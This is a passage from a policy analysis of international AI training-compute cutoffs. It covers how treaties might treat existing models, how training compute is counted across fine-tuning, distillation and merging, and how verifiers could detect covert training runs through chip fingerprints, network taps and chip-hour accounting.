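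Negotiators could instead exempt only models finished before they announced the rule. The verifier would then have to establish when each run ended, and companies following the negotiations could still start runs early to finish before the announcement. This rush might be smaller than it sounds, since the leading developers are already competing to train the best models they can. A deadline would mainly lead them to move chips from research and serving customers to one last run.

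A limit as low as 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP that exempts existing models would also, oddly, forbid a mediocre new model while leaving the most capable ones in use. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit as a margin of safety against more efficient training methods. It is a sensible way to slow future progress, but with the exemption it does nothing about any danger from models that already exist.

### Designs between the two

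A government can let companies keep old models and still regulate them. The lightest option is to require each owner to declare its models above the limit and how much compute it used to train them. This avoids most of the legal and commercial objections and makes backdating harder. A developer might still list an unfinished model to reserve a place for a future one, so the declaration would need to include a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights to prevent the owner from substituting another file later.

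Declaring existing models does not by itself reduce the leader's advantage or stop anyone from improving an old model. It also reveals information, and Daley argues that even narrow compliance data can expose a laboratory's schedule or a country's capacity to mobilise its chips when combined with satellite images, hiring records and publications. A state with a secret military model would have to disclose it or violate the agreement from the start.

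A stricter design would let owners keep their models but not train them further. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes close by limiting post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Customers could go on using the models, so companies would keep most of their revenue at first. But a total ban would also stop developers from using further training to correct known faults. The *Tentative Draft* would let its agency authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, with the approval of two-thirds of its executive council. Owners could still improve their models through tools, better prompts or more compute at inference.

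Governments could close that gap by setting conditions on how models are used. An owner might have to submit its model for testing, limit the compute it uses internally, or keep the model away from AI research. The last condition deals directly with the concern in *AI Breakout Time* because the model would no longer help to build its successor, though customers could still use it.

The difficulty is checking what happens inside the company. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors physical access to leading AI companies, and the right to read their messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. It predicts that these inspectors could verify a ban on autonomous AI research as well as limits on post-training. That may be right, but the proposal would require each country to let its main rival's inspectors into some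 of its most valuable companies. It would also do nothing about open models running on private machines.

Under a phase-out, owners could use their models for a fixed period and would then have to withdraw them. This would let owners recover some of their costs and would eventually remove the models, along with any abilities that better tools might have drawn out of them. But the delay would give owners time to hide copies. Customers might also still depend on the models when the deadline arrives, because the cutoff bars anyone from training replacements of the same size, and governments would then come under pressure to extend the deadline.

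*AI Breakout Time* favours a more flexible version, in which an authority could order further destruction when circumstances changed. In its example, a pause permits Model 8, which is 20 per cent more powerful than Model 7. If someone leaked a method that made algorithms 20 per cent more efficient, the authority should strongly consider ordering the destruction of Model 8 and making Model 7 the new ceiling. This would preserve the breakout time, but owners could not know how long they would be allowed to keep a model, so the rule would be harder to accept than a fixed phase-out.

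### Two states under a 10^25 limit

Suppose State A has a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and State B's best model took 10^25. They agree to forbid training runs above 10^25, counting each new run separately. A has 200,000 H100-equivalents and B has 20,000, all running at 40 per cent of peak speed. The tenfold gap follows Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China.

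| Design | Position of A | Position of B | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-only rule | Keeps its model and can train it further | Can train its model further in the same way | A |
| Declare but keep | As above, but must reveal the model | Learns the size of A's lead | A, though B is better informed |
| Keep but do not train further | Can use its model as it stands | Can train new models up to the limit | A at first, then B |
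| Keep under conditions of use | Can sell access, but not use the model for AI research | Faces little restriction, as its model is within the limit | B, if it can check A's compliance; otherwise A |
| Phase out | Loses its model on the final date | Loses nothing | B, until someone breaks the agreement |

Under the future-only rule, A's chips could complete a legal run of 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours. Five such runs would take about a week and add a tenth of the model's original training compute. That is a larger share than Epoch AI's guess for the reasoning training that separates o1-high from GPT-4o. B could complete only one run in two weeks. A would start with the better model and could also improve it faster.

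Declaration would not change those numbers. But B might refuse to sign, or demand something in return, if it learned that A had a model fifty times larger than any B could now train.

If A cannot train its old model further, its lead over B will shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match A's old one after about three and a half years. A could train equally good new models, but its old one would no longer give it an advantage. B might catch up sooner by distilling A's model, if A sold access to it. But Scher and colleagues' agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would make the limit easier to enforce but prolong A's lead.

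The length of the agreement therefore affects who benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. A would probably still be ahead at the end of a three-year period, but after five years its old model might be worth little.

Conditions of use would stop A from using the model that helps its research most, while B's model is small enough to be exempt. A might accept this if most of the model's revenue came from ordinary customers. But A also has the stronger incentive to cheat, so B couldn't count on any benefit without access to A's laboratories.

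A phase-out would leave the states with models of similar size, but A would still have much more computing power. With its existing chips, A could train another 5 × 10^26 FLOP model in about 72 days, while B would need almost two years. A would quickly recover its lead if the agreement collapsed, so B has good reason to ask for limits on A's chips as well as the withdrawal of its model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related concern that leaving AI chips in existence makes breakout time too short, and they rely on verification and the threat of enforcement to address it.

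In this example, sixty days' notice would let B train a model with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times its previous best. A could not train a new model as large as its existing one in that time, but it could use the same compute to train the existing model further, bringing that model's total to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. B would therefore gain proportionally more from training before the cutoff, and might prefer a late cutoff date to an early one.

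### How much old models can improve, and how long a lead lasts

The disagreement is partly about how much more capable an existing model can become. If today's models are close to their limits, a company that keeps one has little more than a useful product. If tools and inference can keep improving them for years, exempting them would leave much of AI progress outside the cutoff. Daley and PauseAI give good reasons to expect some improvement without training, but neither estimates how much. *AI Breakout Time* claims that GPT-6 will "drastically accelerate" the path to self-improvement, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Developers could provide better evidence by leaving a model's weights unchanged for a year and recording how much its performance improved as they changed everything else.

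The sides also need to know how long a lead would last. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *AI Breakout Time* gives a similar gap of six to eight months between the best closed and open models. Astral Codex Ten estimates that America's tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years. This longer estimate is based on chips, while the other two are based on the models themselves. A country with far more chips than its rival may not have models that are equally far ahead, partly because the rival can learn from them through distillation.

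All these figures are for a follower that can keep increasing its training compute, which a cutoff would prevent. In the two-state example, B could catch up in about two years by training a model as large as A's, but under the limit it would have to wait about three and a half years for better algorithms. A short lead today should therefore do little to reassure a state that is behind, because a rule that covers only future models could make the lead last longer.

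## How is training compute counted when new models build on old ones?

In the two-state example, State A could add 5 × 10^25 FLOP to its old model in about a week, because the agreement counted each run separately. If the agreement had counted old and new training together, State A could not legally have done any of this additional training. Before choosing between those rules, a developer and a verifier need a way to agree on how much compute a single run used.

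### Two ways to estimate a training run

The two standard methods are the ones that providers can use under the AI Act. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved. Chips never run at their peak throughout, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. (Heim and Koessler's paper has the same main title.)

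The parameter method allows six operations per active parameter for each training token. The six comes from the following steps:

1. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts this pair as two operations.
2. In the backward pass, the chip first carries the prediction error back to the previous layer of the model. This takes another two operations per parameter.
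3. The chip then calculates how much the parameter contributed to the error, so that the training software can adjust it. This takes two more.

If a developer freezes some parameters during later training, the third step isn't needed for them, so each takes four operations instead of six. The formula leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer.

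Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. This is only 6 to 7 per cent higher, even though it includes the compute used for attention and accounts for the roughly 5 per cent of training that used texts of 131,000 tokens.

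For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10^11 seconds. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the chips could have performed about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If they achieved 40 per cent of that, the total was 4.4 × 10^25, about 16 per cent above the short formula's result. All these estimates put Llama well over 10^25. But someone who knew only that utilisation usually falls between 20 and 60 per cent could place the total anywhere from 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25.

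Developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second and the size of the model. A hardware estimate that uses this figure will therefore agree with the parameter estimate even if the developer has misstated the model's size. To check one estimate against the other, a verifier needs a separate measurement of chip utilisation.

Experts disagree about which method regulators should prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* that counting operations from the model's design is more precise. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, covers any training technique and reveals less about the model. But when several techniques share the same chips, a verifier cannot tell from chip logs how much compute each one used. If a rule counts only some kinds of training, the verifier will also need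 details of the model and its training.

### What a factor of two does to a declaration

Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work by Epoch AI, which found that the methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most, even when some inputs are guesses. Given the spread among the 23 models, a few pairs of estimates probably differed by more than that.

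Suppose a developer under a 10^25 FLOP limit uses the parameter method and declares 6 × 10^24. A hardware estimate 1.4 times as high would be 8.4 × 10^24, still within the limit, but one twice as high would be 1.2 × 10^25, which would suggest a violation. The verifier could not tell from these numbers whether the developer had lied, left out part of the training or misjudged utilisation. To rule out a violation despite a possible twofold error, the verifier would have to investigate any run declared at more than 5 × 10^24, half the limit.

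Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. In this example the mean is 8.5 × 10^24, so the run would be legal. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which is always lower when the two estimates differ. For estimates of 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it, so a treaty would have to specify which to use. Either one would let a developer bring an illegal run under the limit by understating one of the two estimates.

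The study treats such errors as minor because thresholds usually differ by factors of ten, so mistaking 2 × 10^25 for 4 × 10^25 changes little. That is reasonable when the threshold is only a filter. But under a ban, developers will want to train as close to the limit as they can, so many of the models a verifier has to judge will fall within the margin of error.

### Number formats, mixture-of-experts models and failed runs

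Chips can store numbers with more or less precision. Halving the number of bits per number roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. A cluster that performs 10^25 operations at 16 bits could perform about 2 × 10^25 at 8 bits in the same time. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers could therefore halve its declared total by claiming to have used 16-bit numbers throughout. If a run mixed formats and the logs don't show how much computation used each one, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, which gives the highest total.

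The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This works for current methods, because a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained at 16 bits with the same number of operations. It may work less well for more radical formats. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with additions, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula could then fall as low as 0.16. That figure is only a rough guide, because they derive it from energy use rather than from a count of operations. If it were right, a developer could train a model of the same size on almost forty times as many tokens under the same limit.

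A rule that mentions only floating-point operations could also lead to disputes over whether it covers training that uses whole-number arithmetic. Executive Order 14110 avoided this by counting "integer or floating-point operations", as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, and the formula counts only those. If Llama 3.1 405B had used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on the same data would have taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a 10^25 limit, instead of 3.8 × 10^25. The lower figure is correct because the chips perform fewer operations. But a verifier who knows only a model's total size could overestimate its training compute tenfold.

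Chips also perform operations that most counting rules leave out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the work per parameter by a third, from six operations to eight. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission exclude this recomputation.

Hardware faults have little effect on utilisation. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures lowered utilisation by only about 1 per cent.

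Abandoned runs can be much larger. Erben and colleagues would count only the final run, excluding discarded branches. The European Commission similarly excludes experiments that improve a model only through what the staff learn from them. Under such a rule, a developer could train three versions of a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, keep the best and declare 9 × 10^24, although its chips had performed 2.7 × 10^25. The developer would have used the discarded versions to choose which one to keep, even though they added nothing to its weights.

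A treaty that bans training runs, rather than models, must also apply the limit to abandoned runs. Otherwise a developer could exceed the limit, delete the resulting model, call the run a failure and keep the knowledge it gained.

### Does training before the cutoff date count?

Suppose a company trained a base model with 10^26 FLOP before the cutoff date and gives it another 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning afterwards. A rule could count the model's whole lineage, meaning all the training that contributed to its current weights, count only the new compute, or set a separate cap on post-training, such as the 10^23 FLOP cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. In the table, the first two rules have a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

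| Rule | FLOP counted | Result | What the verifier must know about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the whole lineage | 1.1 × 10^26 | Forbidden: 11 times the limit | Training compute of the base model |
| Count only new compute | 10^25 | Allowed: exactly at the limit | Nothing |
| Cap post-training at 10^23 | 10^25 | Forbidden: 100 times the cap | Whether the run started from existing weights |

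Counting the whole lineage is the strictest rule for old models. The base model is already ten times over the limit, so its owner could not train it any further. Under a limit of 10^27, the owner could still add almost nine times the compute it used for the base model.

Under this rule, errors in an older model's compute total also affect decisions about new training. Suppose the older model has a declared total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP under a 10^25 limit, but the true total could be half or twice that. The owner might have 7 × 10^24 FLOP left, or might already have exceeded the limit by 2 × 10^24. Even perfect monitoring of the new run could not resolve this uncertainty.

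If the rule counts only new compute, the verifier can ignore these old figures, but a company could get around the limit by training the same model repeatedly. After ten separate runs of 10^25 FLOP, the company in the example would have doubled its model's training compute without breaking the limit. A treaty could prevent this by adding up all the training a model has received since the cutoff date, instead of counting each run separately.

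A cap of 10^23 FLOP would allow modest adjustments to a very large model but rule out reinforcement learning on the scale of the example. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on example answers. This is only about 1 per cent of the model's pre-training compute, but it would exceed the cap. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, can take far less. One round took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, so the cap would allow about 200 such rounds.

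A separate cap also requires the verifier to distinguish further training from new training. Under the institute's draft, a developer could get ten times the post-training allowance by reporting further training of an old model as a new run, so the verifier would have to check that each run declared as new started from random weights.

Some operations improve a model more than others, and none of the three rules accounts for this. Epoch AI argues that if OpenAI had spent o1-high's reasoning-training compute on more pre-training instead, performance would barely have changed. It also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. A low cap on post-training partly corrects for this omission, though nobody has worked out how many operations of pre-training one operation of reasoning training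 is worth.

The most practical way to exempt existing models is probably to cap the total post-training each model receives after the cutoff date. Developers would gain nothing by splitting runs, and the verifier would not need to settle disputes about old training. A ban on possessing large models would still raise those disputes because it depends on the lineage total. Developers could at least declare the components separately. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, includes a base model's pre-training in the total and records fine-tuning in its own column. A declaration with the same separation and the date of each run would supply the figures for all three rules.

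### How European and Californian law count modifications

European and Californian law both count training that took place before their rules applied. If a provider used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model in 2024, before the AI Act's rules applied, and uses another 2 × 10^24 to train it further in 2026, the total under the Act is 1.1 × 10^25, which is enough for the presumption of systemic risk.

California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The base model in the example used exactly 10^26 operations, which does not exceed the law's threshold. The reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so the law then covers the model.

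SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, treated fine-tuning separately. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning in the example would have been below that compute threshold.

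Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if its new training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that added 10^25 FLOP would have none of those duties. If the original developer did the same training, it would have to add that compute to the model's total.

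The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. It expects few companies to reach the threshold at present. A company that reaches it by modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission.

Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original model took. If a modifier cannot reasonably find out or estimate it, the Commission substitutes a default threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for systemic-risk models, or a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. In the example, a modifier that knew the base model had taken 10^26 FLOP could add 10^25 without becoming a provider, while one that could not find out would become a provider after adding about 3.3 × 10^24. This gives companies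 a reason to ask for the original figure and to prefer a high estimate of it.

The one-third rule would work badly as part of a cutoff. The Commission presumes that a modification using a third of the original compute changes a model significantly, but the reinforcement learning that greatly improved DeepSeek's R1-Zero at mathematics used well under a third. Four companies could also modify a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original compute, and double its training compute without any of them crossing the threshold. The rule spares most companies that adapt models from paperwork, as the Commission intends, but a cutoff would need to limit the combined effect of successive modifications.

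### Distillation, synthetic data, merging and continuous training

A model can also benefit from training that its own total does not include. The table shows where each of the three rules falls short.

| Technique | Count the whole lineage | Count only new compute | Cap post-training separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Misses the teacher's training | Misses the teacher's training | Does not apply, as the student is a new model |
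| Synthetic data | Counts it only if the rule includes data generation | Misses data generated before the cutoff date | Misses data generated outside the capped run |
| Merging | Counts every parent model | Misses merged models that predate the cutoff | Misses it, as merging needs almost no training |
| Continuous training | Counts all of it | Misses it if each run counts separately | Misses it if the cap applies to each run |

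Distillation is the hardest of the four to count. Epoch AI notes that it uses compute to train the teacher model, to run the teacher to produce examples, and to train the student model. Policies typically count only the student's training. The European Commission expressly excludes the teacher's training, even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. The owner of a 10^26 FLOP model that predates the cutoff could therefore use it to teach a series of new models, each below 10^25 FLOP.

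Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. If the teacher has five times as many parameters and processes every training token once, its forward passes take ten operations per token for each student parameter, while training the student takes six. Under a limit of 10^25 operations that counted both, training the student could then use at most about 3.75 × 10^24.

Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would make the limit too strict, because every student of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would exceed a 10^25 FLOP limit, even a student small enough to run on a phone. Erben and colleagues also see no reliable way to work out what share of an auxiliary model's training compute to attribute to the model it helped. A treaty could instead restrict distillation as one of its conditions for keeping an old model.

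Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, raises a similar problem. Epoch AI reports that generating phi-4's synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training phi-4, though it calls this an extreme case. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate such data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly available, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. A developer could therefore reduce its total by publishing the data, but this would also make the data available to competitors.

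Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, partly so that companies that generate their own data are not worse off than those that buy it. They would include the compute used to generate data that depends on the model being trained, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute.

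Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, which scores the answers of the main model being trained. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train reward models toward the main model's total. Epoch AI regards this as a serious gap, since the quality of the scoring largely determines what the main model learns. Developers under a tight limit would have good reason to put more compute into the reward model.

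Merging combines the weights of two or more models and takes very little computation. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains each of two copies with another 3 × 10^24 on different data, and merges them. Each copy has a total of 9 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add both branches, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above a 10^25 limit. Adding the two copies' totals would mistakenly count the base twice and give 1.8 × 10^25.

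When separately trained models are combined into a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues count only the compute used to train the largest of them. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce a combined model that also counted as 9 × 10^24. The European Commission would count all ten, for a total of 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues accept that their approach could hide compute. They had seen no sign of developers exploiting it when they wrote in 2025, but a cutoff would give developers a reason to try.

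A rule that applies to individual runs can miss the compute used in continuous training. If a company trains its model with slightly less than 10^22 FLOP every week, it will have used about 5 × 10^23 after a year. No single run would come near a cap of 10^23, or reach the 10^22 at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring new training. The European approach prevents this by treating all of a provider's work on a model as one lifecycle. But a lifetime total can only rise, so a model that keeps being trained will eventually cross any fixed limit, even if its recent training has only kept its knowledge up to date.

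## How could a verifier check that no new run exceeds the limit?

A company can show a verifier a training run that it carried out, but not one that never happened. Published designs get around this by starting from the chips. If a verifier knows how many chips a company has and can explain how each one spent its time, the company has no time left for a secret run. A regime of this kind would work in five steps:

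1. Declare. Owners list their chips, and developers report each training run, preferably before it starts.
2. Monitor. Software on the chips, or separate devices in the data centre, record what the chips do.
3. Account. The verifier adds up the declared uses and compares them with all the hours the chips could have worked.
4. Sample. The verifier picks some chips or records at random and examines them closely.
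5. Resolve. The developer explains whatever does not add up, and the verifier decides whether to accept the explanation.

All five steps assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. A cluster missing from the list would escape every one of them.

### Fingerprints on the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the design that later proposals build on. A large model is split across chips during training, and each chip holds some of the model's weights, the numbers that change as it learns. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) interrupts the work at random moments and saves a copy of these weights. It also records a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the copy. Inspectors later read the hashes and ask the chip's owner for the matching weights and the record of the run that produced them. They then have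 to test whether that record is genuine, which is difficult.

Inspectors could probably catch a violation by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model with just under 10^25 FLOP and spreads the work over a year. At full speed the run needs about 314 chips, so a chip picked at random has a 0.3 per cent chance of being one of them. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the chips in the run will save at least one in any 30-day period. A single inspection therefore has a chance q of just under 0.003 of finding evidence. The chance that n inspections all find nothing is (1 − q)^n, so about 770 inspections over the year would give the verifier a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

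Larger training runs are easier to detect because they use more chips. By Shavit's figures, 60 chip inspections a year would be enough to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at the same company. Catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) would take about 24,000 inspections a year, covering almost a quarter of the company's chips.

Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to a shared run, so an international verifier would have to treat the world's chips as a single fleet. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require ten times as many. The world's stock has since passed 20 million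 chips, which would double these numbers if those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A snapshot from early in a run does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped the run before it exceeded the limit. To catch smaller violations, the verifier could aim to detect runs half as large by inspecting twice as many chips.

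The chips would need firmware that their owner cannot replace, a protected place to store the fingerprints, and packaging that shows signs of tampering. Some of this existed in 2023. Nvidia had used a similar firmware lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips, and several chip designers had agreed to adopt a security component with a published design. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary features. Shavit lists unsolved problems but gives no timetable. One problem is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. Until inspectors can recognise such work reliably, owners would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

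### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of chips. For declared uses, the verifier must check that the developer did the work it described and that this work obeyed the rule. Under a compute cutoff, the second check means comparing the amount of compute used with the limit. For undeclared uses, the verifier must check that known clusters did no additional work and that nobody has a hidden cluster.

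A developer that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so a regime's chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check does. More inspection of declared runs achieves little if known clusters can do undeclared work unnoticed. Small violations in two places can also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this, for example by setting each check's threshold at half the overall threshold.

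They describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle support all of the checks by itself.

| Layer | Source of evidence | What exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of its own work | Early versions from several chip designers | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data that passes between chips | Suitable taps still to be designed or identified | The best version requires new hardware next to the chips |
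| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Sensors still to be chosen or built; methods of analysis incomplete | Large margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations | Ready to start | Depends on who knows, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Employees who answer inspectors' questions | Ready to start | Employees may lie convincingly |
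| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Already in use by states | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

Chips that record their own work could give the most precise evidence, but they are the hardest to secure. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential model testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined using such features. However, Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

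Taps and sensors avoid this cost because technicians can add them to existing chips. Each chip might need its own device, which would mean millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. In both cases, the verifier has to infer what a chip did from measurements taken outside it.

The three layers that rely on people need almost no new technology, and large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. These numbers may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to notice and report a secret run.

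Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they stress that many of the required technologies have yet to be built or tested. They say only that states could "eventually" use all six layers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic and says a verifier can check the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. Much of the difference probably comes from whom they expect the verifier to face. An auditor can already read a cooperative company's usage records, whereas Baker and colleagues ask what would work against a state determined to deceive its inspectors.

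They designed their checks for "large-scale" use, which they define as work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a limit of 10^24 would be well below that scale.

### Network taps

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe needs single-purpose monitoring hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where they can analyse sensitive data without exposing it. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the United States arrange for "a fully verifiable data center" to be built.

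*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system meant to be ready sooner because it uses mostly parts that are already for sale. A tap on the cable connecting a group of AI servers to the outside computes hashes of all data passing through it, and only these hashes leave the building. The company keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly.

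The verifier can later pick some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The company feeds that data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. The company and the verifier each supply some of these computers and trust their own. Each side's computers separately confirm that the data matches the hashes, repeat the computation and check whether it complied with the rule. A result can leave the isolated set only if both sides' computers produce the same result.

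The company must submit its hashes before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, so it cannot prepare a false account for those alone. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, because collecting evidence is separate from judging it. A company that cheats would therefore have to hide its work from future detection methods as well as current ones.

In this design, each side watches the other's output through optical splitters, which are pieces of fused glass that an inspector can examine under a microscope. This avoids the need for a chip that both sides must trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics for treaty inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Both sides still need guards, cameras and occasional inspections to make sure no cable bypasses the splitters.

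Cankaya aims to design a system that costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and takes weeks or months to install. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its flaws before anyone tests the system in a laboratory.

Cankaya also argues that checking a model's total training FLOP is too coarse to stop covert development. The system therefore collects evidence about every pass of data through a model, including ordinary use by customers. A plain compute cutoff requires much less evidence, but a verifier who wants to rule out a small secret run may need that much detail anyway, as the arithmetic of chip-hours shows.

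### Accounting for every chip-hour

Chip-hours are the simplest measure for a company to report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would confirm that the compute they can see matches the published split, and that the company has no other compute in use. Lifland argues that a rule requiring approval for large training runs also depends on these checks, since a company could otherwise train on chips the auditors never see.

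In the procedure Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also identify the code, the data and any further jobs or AI agents that the job launched. For a customer's request, it would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output was later used for training.

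The company would then convert the hours of different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and estimate how long its chips were idle. It might publish the result every two weeks, along with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. In one example, research that improves capabilities uses 64 per cent of the compute, serving customers uses 19 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle.

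The basic version requires a database and access for auditors, but no new chips. Larsen and Dean concede that this version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat. They claim that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even during a slowdown.

If the error is 6 per cent of all compute, a company that claims to meet the 15 per cent cap on capabilities research might be using 21 per cent. That would weaken the slowdown but not cancel it, whereas a limit on individual training runs can tolerate far less error.

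Take a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that runs for 30 days at 40 per cent of peak speed:

10^5 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP

If the auditors cannot explain 1 per cent of this work, the unexplained computation is 10^24 FLOP, enough for one full training run at a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and 6 per cent would be enough for six. The table shows how long the unexplained share would take to add up to one full run at each limit.

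| Limit | With 1 per cent unexplained | With 6 per cent unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months | 7 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 16 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 13 years |

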